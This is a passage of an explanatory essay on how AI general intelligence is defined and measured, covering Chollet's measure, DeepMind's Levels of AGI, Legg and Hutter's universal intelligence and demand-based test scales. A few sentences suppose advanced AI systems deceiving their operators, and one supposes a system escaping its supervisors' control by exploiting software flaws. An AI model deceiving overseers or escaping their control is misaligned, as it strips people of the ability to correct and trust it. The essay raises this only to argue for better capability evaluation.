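The paper acknowledged that transformers, the design behind these models, use a fixed amount of computing on each input, so they cannot carry out many simple procedures that need more. Later models loosened this limit by working through intermediate steps before answering. Ebtekar and colleagues describe leading models in 2026 as moving quickly towards general and even universal forms of computation.

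Other researchers have found that the preference for simplicity depends on a network's design. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that networks favour a function f in proportion to about 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is the function's complexity. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so this preference roughly offsets the greater number of complex functions. LeCun instead counts every function once, and almost all of them are complex.

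*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) examined untrained networks of many designs and found that the preference for simple functions comes from particular components, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Networks with some other components favour complex functions. The researchers also built a network with no preference for any level of complexity, and it was practically useless.

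A strong preference for simple functions is not always best. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for replacements for the ReLU, a common activation function in neural networks. On image tasks, the best replacements were nearly identical to standard activation functions. On several other tasks, replacements that favoured more complex functions did better. This supports a modest version of Goldfeder and colleagues' claim about specialisation, since fitting the learner to the task improved results even on tasks with real patterns.

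### Objections to the reply

Goldblum and colleagues rely on evidence that past data were simple. Ebtekar and colleagues object that this evidence cannot show that future data will be simple, because the no free lunch theorem also applies to predicting future problems from past ones.

They illustrate this with an imaginary population of creatures. Each is born with a fixed rule for the numbers 0 to 18, and the correct rule is to leave every number unchanged. Each day, the creatures face a new number, and those that get it wrong die. After three days, every survivor has been right three times. But if the original population had equally many creatures with each possible rule, the survivors will do no better than chance on the fourth day.

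Wolpert made a similar objection to earlier attempts to use Kolmogorov complexity to refute his theorem. In his view, they just assume that simple problems are more likely, which is consistent with the theorem.

The objection is correct, but it applies to specialists as much as to generalists. A plumber also has to assume that tomorrow's pipes will behave like today's. The philosopher David Hume raised this problem in the eighteenth century, and it limits what anyone can prove about any kind of learning.

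Simplicity also depends on the programming language. Switching between two languages changes the complexity of any data by at most a fixed amount, which matters little for very long data. But as Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction*, the difference for any particular string can be as large as one likes, depending on the languages chosen. For example, *Hamlet* would be extremely simple in a language with a one-letter command that prints the whole play.

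Ebtekar and colleagues accept this and propose measuring simplicity relative to the information a learner already has. "Text of Hamlet" is a sufficient description for someone who knows where to find the play. They prove that if an ideal learner favours programs that are short in this sense, a rival can do substantially better only if the rival's program already contains extra information about the data. Their ideal learner needs unlimited computing time, so nobody can build it. Sterkenburg doubts that such ideals offer much guidance, because any version a computer could run is no longer guaranteed to succeed on every computable pattern.

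He bases this on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which is a more serious problem for Hassabis than LeCun's count is. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can construct a sequence that it will never learn to predict, by always choosing the digit it considers less likely. This sequence is computable, because another program could generate it by running a copy of the predictor.

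Therefore, no learning program can learn every computable sequence, even with unlimited time, memory and data. If Hassabis means that a single learning method could master anything computable, he is wrong. He could still be right in the weaker sense that, for every computable task, the system has some state that would perform it. In practice, a person would probably meet a sequence they could not learn for this reason only when playing against an opponent with a complete working copy of their brain.

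Simple data can also be impossible to learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2024 reply, gives the example of pseudorandom generators. These short programs turn a short secret key into a long string of digits that looks random. A 256-bit key could produce a billion digits with tiny Kolmogorov complexity. But if the generator is secure, predicting the next digit noticeably better than chance without the key would take an impossible amount of computing time.

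Goldblum and colleagues therefore need to claim both that real data are simple and that a learner can find the patterns in them with the computing power it has. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of this called epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

On this view, the same data can look random to one observer and structured to another with more computing power. People describe a gas by a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure, and treat the movements of its molecules as random. LeCun suggests on the AI Podcast that those movements may contain strong patterns that people are not equipped to perceive, and this view lends his suggestion some support. A machine might find such patterns, but LeCun's count doesn't show that they exist.

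### Limited resources

Goldfeder and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on random problems. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a finite set of tasks will do better at them.

This assumes that every task needs its own share. Many tasks use the same skills, so someone who has learned to read does not have to learn again for law, medicine and cookery. A system can also learn a task when the need arises instead of preparing for every task in advance. Goldfeder and colleagues rely on this when they say that SAI need not have every skill at once.

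A single system could also contain many specialists and choose between them. Goldblum and colleagues calculated how much data this choice would take. With 100 million candidate models and 20,000 test cases, the chosen model's error on new cases would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the test cases, with more than 99% confidence. They call the procedure impractical because someone would have to build and run all those models, but the no free lunch theorem does not determine how much work that must take.

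How broad a learner can be in our world depends on how much its tasks have in common. Suppose a system has learned a hundred tasks. If the next hundred take as many resources to learn as the first, the system will soon reach its limits and have to specialise. If they take only a tenth as many, it can become very broad. Researchers can find out which is closer to the truth only by training systems on more tasks and measuring the resources used.

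## Why measure machines against humans, and what speaks against it?

### The case for the human yardstick

Someone who thinks people are specialised can still have good reasons to measure machines against them. Humans are the only example of broad intelligence that nearly everyone accepts. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet observes that people rarely see intelligence in anything very unlike themselves. An octopus's camouflage is complex and adapts to its surroundings, yet few people think of it as intelligent. It would be hard to convince anyone that a high score on a test of octopus skills meant intelligence.

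The comparison with humans is also concrete. An examiner can give a person and a machine the same task and compare the results. Goertzel calls the human level arbitrary and has written that AGI is "not intrinsically tied to any particular characteristics of human beings". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) cites his explanation that researchers still concentrate on the human level because it is a more definite target, which makes evaluation easier.

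Much of what people want to know about AI also involves comparing it with people. An employer thinking of replacing a translator needs to know whether the machine translates as well as the translator, not how well it performs on average over all computable tasks. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* criticizes most existing comparisons but keeps humans as the reference for this reason. Comparing AI with people shows when it could automate their work and helps policymakers and the public judge risks. The risk of losing control of AI also depends partly on how its abilities compare with ours, since supervisors can catch a system deceiving them only if they can follow what it does well enough.

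An arbitrary unit can serve these purposes well, and using it doesn't imply that the thing it is based on is ideal. The same paper mentions horsepower, a unit introduced by James Watt that can measure the power of both a mill and a light bulb. Engineers can use it without treating horses as the standard for a good engine.

### Chollet's measure of learning

Chollet wants to compare machines with people, but he thinks most comparisons wrongly focus on skill at particular tasks. No one is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must have learned, and could probably have learned many other things instead. A machine's skill is weaker evidence of a general ability to learn, because its developers can produce that skill by writing a solution into the program or by giving it almost unlimited practice. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of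 play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. In simplified form, a system's score on one task is:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Its intelligence is the average of these scores over a chosen set of tasks, with each task weighted by its value. How to set such weights is a dispute of its own. The terms in the formula have these meanings:

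- Skill is how well the system performs on new cases after training.
- Prior knowledge is the share of a good solution that the system contained before training.
- Experience is the relevant information in the training that was new to the system, on the same scale. A slow learner that needs the same lesson many times accumulates more experience than a fast one.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing after combining the system's initial knowledge with the simplest method that fits its training.

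Chollet defines these shares using Kolmogorov complexity. A system starts with half of a solution if access to the system halves the length of the shortest program that produces it.

He uses a small example to show why a method that fits the training examples may not be enough. A learner sees that the right answer is "false" for −0.75 and "true" for 0.15. The very short rule "true for every number above 0" fits both examples, but it fails if the next number is −0.1 and the right answer is "true". A longer program that stored both examples and copied the answer from the nearest one would succeed.

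For example, suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with 0.2 of the solution. If one needs 0.3 of experience, it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. If the other needs 0.8, it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5, so it is half as intelligent on this task. A system that contained the whole solution from the start would have a generalisation difficulty of zero and score zero, however well it performed.

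Fully measuring prior knowledge is impractical, so Chollet recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge, can learn the same tasks and can reach the same level of skill. The system that needs less experience to reach that level is more intelligent. He thinks people are born with some understanding of objects, of agents that pursue goals, of small numbers and of basic geometry. A fair test for people and machines should assume this knowledge and nothing people have to learn, such as language. He designed ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, to meet these conditions, and ARC-AGI-3 is a later test in the same series.

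### Why Chollet keeps to human tasks

Chollet says human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense" and compares it to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna, but people can also climb Everest and swim the Channel. They still couldn't survive on Venus or in most of the universe.

He gives evidence that human minds are limited in a similar way. People do almost as well as possible at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Both tasks can use the same map, but only finding a short route resembles the navigation people evolved to do. People are also good at fitting flat shapes together, much worse with solid ones, and practically unable to do it in four dimensions.

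If no intelligence is universal, anyone who measures intelligence has to choose a range of tasks. Chollet chooses human tasks because he thinks they are the only range that researchers can "meaningfully approach and assess" at present. He concludes that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary".

His argument supports "legitimate" better than "necessary". It shows that researchers must choose some range of tasks, but that range could include tasks people cannot do, if researchers can check the results another way. For example, laboratory measurements can confirm a computer's prediction of a protein's shape even if no person could have made the prediction. Chollet also expects that researchers could build systems that learn more efficiently than people or learn a wider range of tasks.

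His definition may also leave out part of what people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, questions whether the everyday idea is just efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. A doctor with forty years of practice may learn more slowly than a student and still handle a difficult diagnosis more intelligently.

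### Levels of AGI

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, rates AI systems by what they can do, regardless of how they gained those abilities. It gives each system a performance level and classifies it as narrow or general.

| Level | Performance | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software |
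| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The grammar checker Grammarly |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

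To qualify for a level, a general system has to reach it on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at level 1, "Emerging AGI", though it was Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays.

"Skilled adults" are a different group for each task. For example, the scale compares a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes level 2 much harder to reach than its name, "Competent," suggests. The median accountant is not also a median translator, programmer and structural engineer, so a system that reached level 2 across a long list of professional tasks would have a wider range of skills than any person has ever had.

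Genewein and colleagues overlook this when they equate Competent AGI with the "median human-level". The median human cannot translate Finnish at all, whereas the median skilled adult for that task is a working Finnish translator. Both papers come from Google DeepMind, and Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both. In DeepMind's more recent framework, Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by using the same broad sample of adults for every task.

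Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks count or what share of them a general system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people are not consistently good at everything either. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the scale still treats a system as either general or not. As *Defining AI Agents* reports, they propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are.

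Morris and colleagues intend the levels to help with practical questions about jobs and control. They expect widespread job losses at the Expert level. They think the most extreme risks are most likely at the two highest levels, where a system that outperforms its operators at many tasks might deceive them. But they warn that the order in which a system acquires skills may matter too. A system that became expert in chemical engineering before it was any good at ethical reasoning could be dangerous while its overall level was still low.

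### Three criteria and seven failed definitions

Goldfeder and colleagues think that definitions like these give the field the wrong goal. They say that a useful definition must be feasible, meaning that someone could in theory build the system it describes. It must be internally consistent, so if it claims to be general, it has to be general in a meaningful way. It must also be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They list seven definitions and give one fault for each:

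| Definition, in brief | Credited to | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds a well-educated adult | Hendrycks and colleagues | Not consistent |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Morris and colleagues | Not consistent |
| Can do nearly any cognitive task that humans can | Hassabis | Not consistent |
| Acquires skills efficiently over a range of tasks | Chollet | Not consistent |
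| Does a wide range of tasks at or above human level | Morris and colleagues | Not feasible |
| Achieves goals in a wide range of environments | Legg and Hutter | Not feasible |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | Not assessable |

The definition based on economically valuable work appears twice, with a different source and a different fault each time. The first attribution is a mistake, because the definition comes from OpenAI's charter. Morris and colleagues quote it, credit it to OpenAI and criticise it for leaving out abilities that may have no clear economic value, such as emotional intelligence. The definition can have both faults, since Goldfeder and colleagues note that some definitions have more than one, but the faults need different remedies. Dropping the word "general" from the name would make OpenAI's definition consistent but no easier to assess.

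Goldfeder and colleagues call four of the seven definitions inconsistent because those definitions apply the word "general" to a system that covers only what humans can do or only what is valuable. This is a weak reason to reject them. We call a hospital general even though it cannot treat every illness, and Chollet explicitly defines "generality" as the ability to handle new tasks within the range of human experience. The measures would also give the same results under another name. GPT-5 would still get 57% if Hendrycks and colleagues called their measure an "educated adult score".

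Goldfeder and colleagues expect the objection that they are arguing about semantics, and answer that semantics are extremely important when defining the goal of a whole field. In their view, the belief that humans are general has led researchers to define AGI as imitating humans, which is "far too limited a goal". This is a good reason not to make human performance the final goal, but it isn't a reason to stop using it as a measure, since a coach can compare a runner's times with the national record and still want the runner to beat it.

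They reject the broader definition they credit to Morris and colleagues because no system with finite resources could perform so many tasks so well. But Competent AGI only has to match a median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Together, the people of a large city can do most of these tasks with finite resources. The objection is stronger against Legg and Hutter, whose definition covers every computable environment.

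Assessability is the most serious of the three problems. Goldfeder and colleagues say that anyone who defines intelligence by performance will have to test a system on an ever-growing list of tasks. Morris and colleagues accept that no one can list every task, and they propose a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding to. If a system passes most of it, including the new tasks, its remaining failures are probably too unusual to matter in practice. Pollsters reason similarly when they question a thousand voters instead of all of them. But pollsters can draw names at random from a list of voters, and there is no such list of tasks. Measuring learning speed also requires choosing tasks, so SAI has a version of the same problem.

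### Is the human level a moving target?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also criticize human-level intelligence as a "shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled standard". This criticism would still apply if everyone stopped using the word "general".

The benchmark shifts because people tend to revise it when machines catch up. Many once regarded chess as a pinnacle of human intellect, then decided it was not enough after computers mastered it. Chollet makes a good case that people were right to think chess requires broad intelligence in humans, who have to learn it, but wrong to assume it would require the same in a machine. On his account, they corrected a mistake about what chess skill shows rather than raising the standard.

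The human level also shifts as people get better tools. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers in your head is very hard, but a calculator makes it easy. Genewein and colleagues point out that, if any tool is allowed, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it for the answer. Their definition of superintelligence therefore limits the human experts to 2010 technology, an arbitrary cutoff that keeps the standard fixed.

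### Can one number describe an intelligence?

The standard is vague because there is no agreed way to combine different strengths and weaknesses into one level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a complete list of mental tasks, with a weight for each and a formula that turns the results into a single score. A system might score 3.56 on this model and very differently on another that is about equally plausible.

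Burnell and colleagues avoid part of this problem by reporting a profile instead of one score. If a system is above the 50th percentile in all ten of their faculties, any weighted average of those percentiles will also be above 50, so nobody needs to agree on the weights. The weights matter when a system is at the 95th percentile in reasoning, say, and the 20th in social cognition. Researchers also have to decide how to combine the tasks within each faculty, so a profile only reduces the vagueness.

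Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human standard "arguably unprincipled" because other animals presumably have general intelligence too. They ask why apes should not be the standard instead. Choosing humans gives extra weight to what people are good at, such as learning languages, and too little to what they are bad at, such as abstract logic. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) calls human-level intelligence a "sociological comparison" and denies that it can define AGI.

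The human standard seems arbitrary as an account of what intelligence is. But a sociological comparison is the right kind for questions about jobs, schools and laws, because there the concern is that machines might replace people, not other animals.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls the human level "neither a neutral target nor a single threshold" and recommends asking which parts of human competence AI systems replicate, scale up or bypass. This keeps the useful part of comparing machines with people, without requiring anyone to decide when a machine has reached the human level overall.

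### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will ever go through a humanlike stage. They call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than most people at others. It may combine brilliant insights with bizarre mistakes on the same subject. They expect this because AI systems have a different architecture from brains, did not evolve, and have goals their makers gave them.

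They build on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls such systems "savant systems". She argues that to make a chatbot match a normal person, developers would have to improve it in many ways but also "dumb down" some abilities it already has. Genewein and colleagues also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current systems already are. They mention recent AI achievements such as a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the conversion of a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks.

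According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, the idea that any system must pass through the human level on its way from below human intelligence to far above it assumes that intelligence lies on a single scale. If intelligence consists of a great many separate abilities, there is no single human level to pass through and no single highest level to reach.

Their view changes how to interpret tests. Researchers can make an image-recognition program mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle by altering the photograph in ways that people cannot see. Research by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 found that these programs respond consistently to real features of the images that are invisible to people. The mistake looks absurd because the program uses a different method. Critics often take such errors as proof that the program never understood what it was looking at, but people also make ridiculous mistakes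 when they look at optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that sceptics should not treat one strange failure as evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, nor should enthusiasts treat a high IQ score as evidence of broad humanlike abilities. One test result helps predict a person's other abilities because of the correlations behind *g*, but nobody can assume that a machine's abilities are correlated in the same way.

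This is a problem for one of the rules proposed by Morris and colleagues. They say testers can show that a system is not an AGI at a given level just by identifying tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Applied strictly, this rule would disqualify a system that made a few odd mistakes but was excellent at everything else. They also expect the pass mark to be below 100%, which suggests that counting failures over a broad sample of tasks would be a better rule. A single failure can still be a good reason not to use a system. For example, a driverless car that cannot recognise one common type of lorry is unsafe, however intelligent it is in general.

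*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* argues that people and AI systems tend to make mistakes on the same questions, provided researchers have a good measure of difficulty. It cites a study of simple tasks, such as addition and anagrams, in which success was related to measures of each question's difficulty. If this holds more widely, human results are some guide to where a machine will fail, but they aren't reliable enough to replace testing the machine.

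If AI is even moderately strange, waiting for it to reach the human level is a poor way to detect danger. Schneider warns that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superintelligent might be caught off guard. A system that made childish counting mistakes could still escape its supervisors' control if it was much better than they were at finding flaws in software. To see this danger coming, the supervisors would need to compare the system with people at that particular skill, because an overall score could hide the difference.

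### Has AI already reached the human level?

In a *Nature* comment, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that AI already has human-level intelligence and call the evidence "clear". A few months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had rated GPT-5 little more than halfway to the level of a well-educated adult. The two groups reached different conclusions because they apply different standards, as AI did not improve enough in those months to explain the difference.

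Goldfeder and colleagues think confusion over the meaning of AGI has led to claims like the one in *Nature*. They object that language alone is not enough for intelligence, and cite a test suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. But Morris and colleagues do not require an AGI to do physical tasks. A system without a body that could explain how to make coffee in any kitchen would fail Wozniak's test but could still qualify as an AGI on their scale.

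A similar disagreement arose in 2023, when Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGIs because they could discuss and do such a wide range of things. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth was not enough if the models' answers were unreliable. Both disputes are more about which tasks count and how reliably a system has to do them than about what the systems can do.

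### Does the yardstick encourage replacing people?

One reason to compare machines with people is to find out when machines could replace them. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that this kind of testing also makes replacement more likely. Researchers usually consider a problem solved when an AI working alone beats a human working alone, so they put more effort into systems that work alone than into the abilities a good colleague needs, such as asking useful questions and admitting uncertainty.

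The AI system that scores best on its own is not always the most useful to work with. Kulveit and colleagues cite research that found that making an AI more accurate can worsen the joint results of the AI and its user, because the user finds it harder to predict when the AI will be wrong. In another study, non-experts produced work closer to expert quality when a language model commented on their drafts, but experts' work got worse when the model did the main writing.

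Kulveit and colleagues would still test AI on its own as a cheap first check, and they accept that driverless cars need such tests. Before the release of a system meant for people to use, they would also test how much it helps real users. Testing with real users costs more and takes longer, so they suggest using simulated users early on, although simulations probably understate how tired, emotional and varied real people are.

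Their proposal changes what researchers compare, but it still needs a human baseline. To find out how much an AI helps someone, researchers have to know how well that person, or someone similar, does without it.

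## Can intelligence be measured without reference to humans?

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would not depend on how well humans do, but they began by comparing psychologists' definitions of human intelligence. They found that many describe an individual pursuing goals in surroundings it does not fully know, so that it has to learn. They summarized these definitions by saying that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into a formula that could apply equally to a person, a dog or a program.

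### The formula

They call the result universal intelligence and write it as the Greek letter upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions in response to what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. After each action, it gives the agent an observation and a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
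- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.
- Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate and that never pays more than 1 in total.

In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps track of past tosses can do better. The agent can learn the goal from the rewards, as a dog learns from treats, so nobody has to explain it.

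The environments cannot all have the same weight, because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 next, which would be marked wrong on an IQ test. The no free lunch theorem does not apply to this measure because the weights are unequal.

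A complex environment can be easy. If an environment full of intricate events gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, even an agent that does nothing will get a perfect score.

### A specialist and a generalist

Suppose there are only three environments. One rewards the agent for pressing the left button, another rewards it for switching buttons every turn, and the third is chess. The specialist plays perfect chess and can do nothing else. The generalist is a simple program that remembers its recent moves and repeats whatever has earned rewards. It learns both button games but loses at chess. The program lengths below are unrealistically short to keep the arithmetic easy.

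| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left button | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Switching buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 0 |
| Universal intelligence | | | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The generalist scores about ten times as high. Legg and Hutter likewise rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic learning program, because Deep Blue cannot exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

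AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more credence, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter don't know how well people would score. They expect people to do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for human senses. They suggest that some learning programs might compare well with us.

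Goldfeder and colleagues reject this definition as infeasible because it covers infinitely many environments. But it gives every agent a score and doesn't require any agent to reach the maximum. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) also proves that an ordinary program can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing enough of AIXI's early moves in a table. The table would be impractically large, so this answers the objection only in theory.

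Universal intelligence differs greatly from Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency, which gives no credit for stored solutions. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, an agent scores the same whether it succeeds by a clever algorithm or a gigantic lookup table.

### Why nobody can calculate the score

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that describes an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those keep running with no way to tell whether they will ever finish.

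Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. They compare theirs with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no pattern. Nobody can check for every possible pattern, but statisticians can check for many, using the definition as a guide. A test of intelligence could similarly try an agent in a large sample of environments. It could also replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length.

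This is a good reply, but it assumes that there is a definite quantity to approximate.

### Changing the language

An environment's complexity depends on the programming language used to describe it, as is true of any data. Even a small difference in complexity matters here, because each bit of difference doubles or halves the environment's weight.

Suppose someone invents a second language for the toy case. In this language, a program that begins with 1 means "chess", and a program that begins with 0 means "run the rest in the first language". Chess now takes one bit, and the button games each take one bit more than before.

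| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left button | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Switching buttons | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Universal intelligence | | | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The specialist now scores more than three times as high as the generalist, although neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter prove that the choice of language can have much worse effects. They imagine an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a chosen course of action, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. In a language that gives this environment most of the weight, an agent that follows the course scores almost as high as any agent can, however stupid the course is, even if it is to do nothing. They also show that a suitable language can bring AIXI's score close to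 0 while other agents score close to 1.

In 2007, Legg and Hutter acknowledged that their measure's rankings could change with the choice of language, but they still listed objectivity among its strengths. In 2015, Hutter and Leike called the measure "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can do at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. If one agent does better somewhere, there is always another environment that gives more reward for its rival's choices than for its own. We therefore can't avoid weights by looking for an agent that beats another in this way and so comes out ahead in any language.

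### Can the measure be rescued?

One remedy is to allow only "natural" languages, which would exclude a language with a one-bit command for chess, but "natural" is hard to define. Markus Müller tried to define it by calculating how easily each language can imitate the others, but Leike and Hutter report that the calculation has no solution.

Another idea is to pick a standard language and allow only languages with short translators to and from it, but somebody still has to pick the standard. Short translators also allow a lot of bias. In the toy case, one extra bit was enough to run any program from the first language in the second. In one of Leike and Hutter's constructions, ten bits are enough to run ordinary programs in a language that makes AIXI stick to a chosen course unless it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward from it.

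*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accepts that a bad choice of weights can stop AIXI from ever learning to act well, and suggests making it explore more. Exploration can help an agent overcome its initial assumptions, although Leike and Hutter warn that it may mean trying actions the agent knows are probably very damaging or dangerous. But exploration doesn't fix the measure of intelligence, because the scores still depend on the examiner's weights.

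Legg and Hutter gave the most practical reply at the start. They found that the choice of natural language had little effect on how their simple example agents ranked, and they expected the same of highly intelligent machines. Leike and Hutter show that some languages reverse a ranking, but they don't show that any language people actually use would do so. Researchers could check by scoring the same agents in several ordinary languages and trusting only the rankings that agree.

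Even then, the preference for simple environments needs a defence. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this as a basis for their definition. Someone can prefer simple explanations without thinking that success in simple environments should count for more. For example, a doctor who looks for the simplest diagnosis may still think complicated cases test a colleague better.

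### Tests for people and programs

Researchers had begun to base tests on complexity before Legg and Hutter published their formula. In José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, people or programs complete letter sequences of calculated complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12, and the next letter is g, because a, z, y, x alternates with a, c, e, g. Legg and Hutter report that people who took the test got "intuitively reasonable results". Their main criticism is that the test measures only whether someone can find a pattern, not whether they can act on it.

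Ordinary IQ tests are a poor way to compare people with machines. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) reports that in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs that scored about as well on these tests as a person would. As Legg and Hutter point out, a program made only to answer IQ questions could be nearly useless for anything else.

In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed the anytime intelligence test, which they hoped would work for machines, humans and other animals. The test uses computer-generated interactive environments and adapts to the subject's level. The examiner can stop at any time. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) explains that a short session gives a rough estimate and a longer one improves it. The task stays the same for every subject, but the interface changes, so a chimpanzee might press coloured panels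 for fruit while a program receives numbers.

Researchers built a prototype test and used it to compare people with AI algorithms. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) concludes that the results showed the test "does not measure intelligence properly", but did not show that it wasn't universal. A test can be universal, in the sense that very different subjects can take it, and still measure the wrong thing.

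Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, designed a test to estimate the value of Legg and Hutter's formula. They also suggested choosing the weights so that an agent acting at random scores one half, which would give the scale a fixed point that doesn't depend on humans.

None of these tests has become a standard. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) surveys proposals, including the anytime test, and finds that there is still "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

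### Measuring what a task demands

Another approach is to start with what each task requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates test questions on 18 scales. Hernández-Orallo is a co-author, and Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the study has since appeared in *Nature*.

Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds. Five cover knowledge of different subjects. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above", and every level has a written description and three example questions.

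In one psychological test, for instance, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for it? This question might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and at level 0 for working with numbers.

The researchers had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on all 18 scales. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and then settled on a level for each one. GPT-4o's agreement with those levels averaged 0.86, where 1 is the maximum.

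They then gave the questions to 15 language models from the OpenAI, LLaMA and DeepSeek families. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. To keep the scales separate, they counted only questions on which no other demand was higher than the one being measured. For knowledge of natural science, this left 3,785 questions, on which Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3.

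The model answered 62% of those questions correctly. If the test had contained 500 copies of each level 5 question, its score would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3. Unlike a percentile, the 4.3 also doesn't depend on how other models or people perform.

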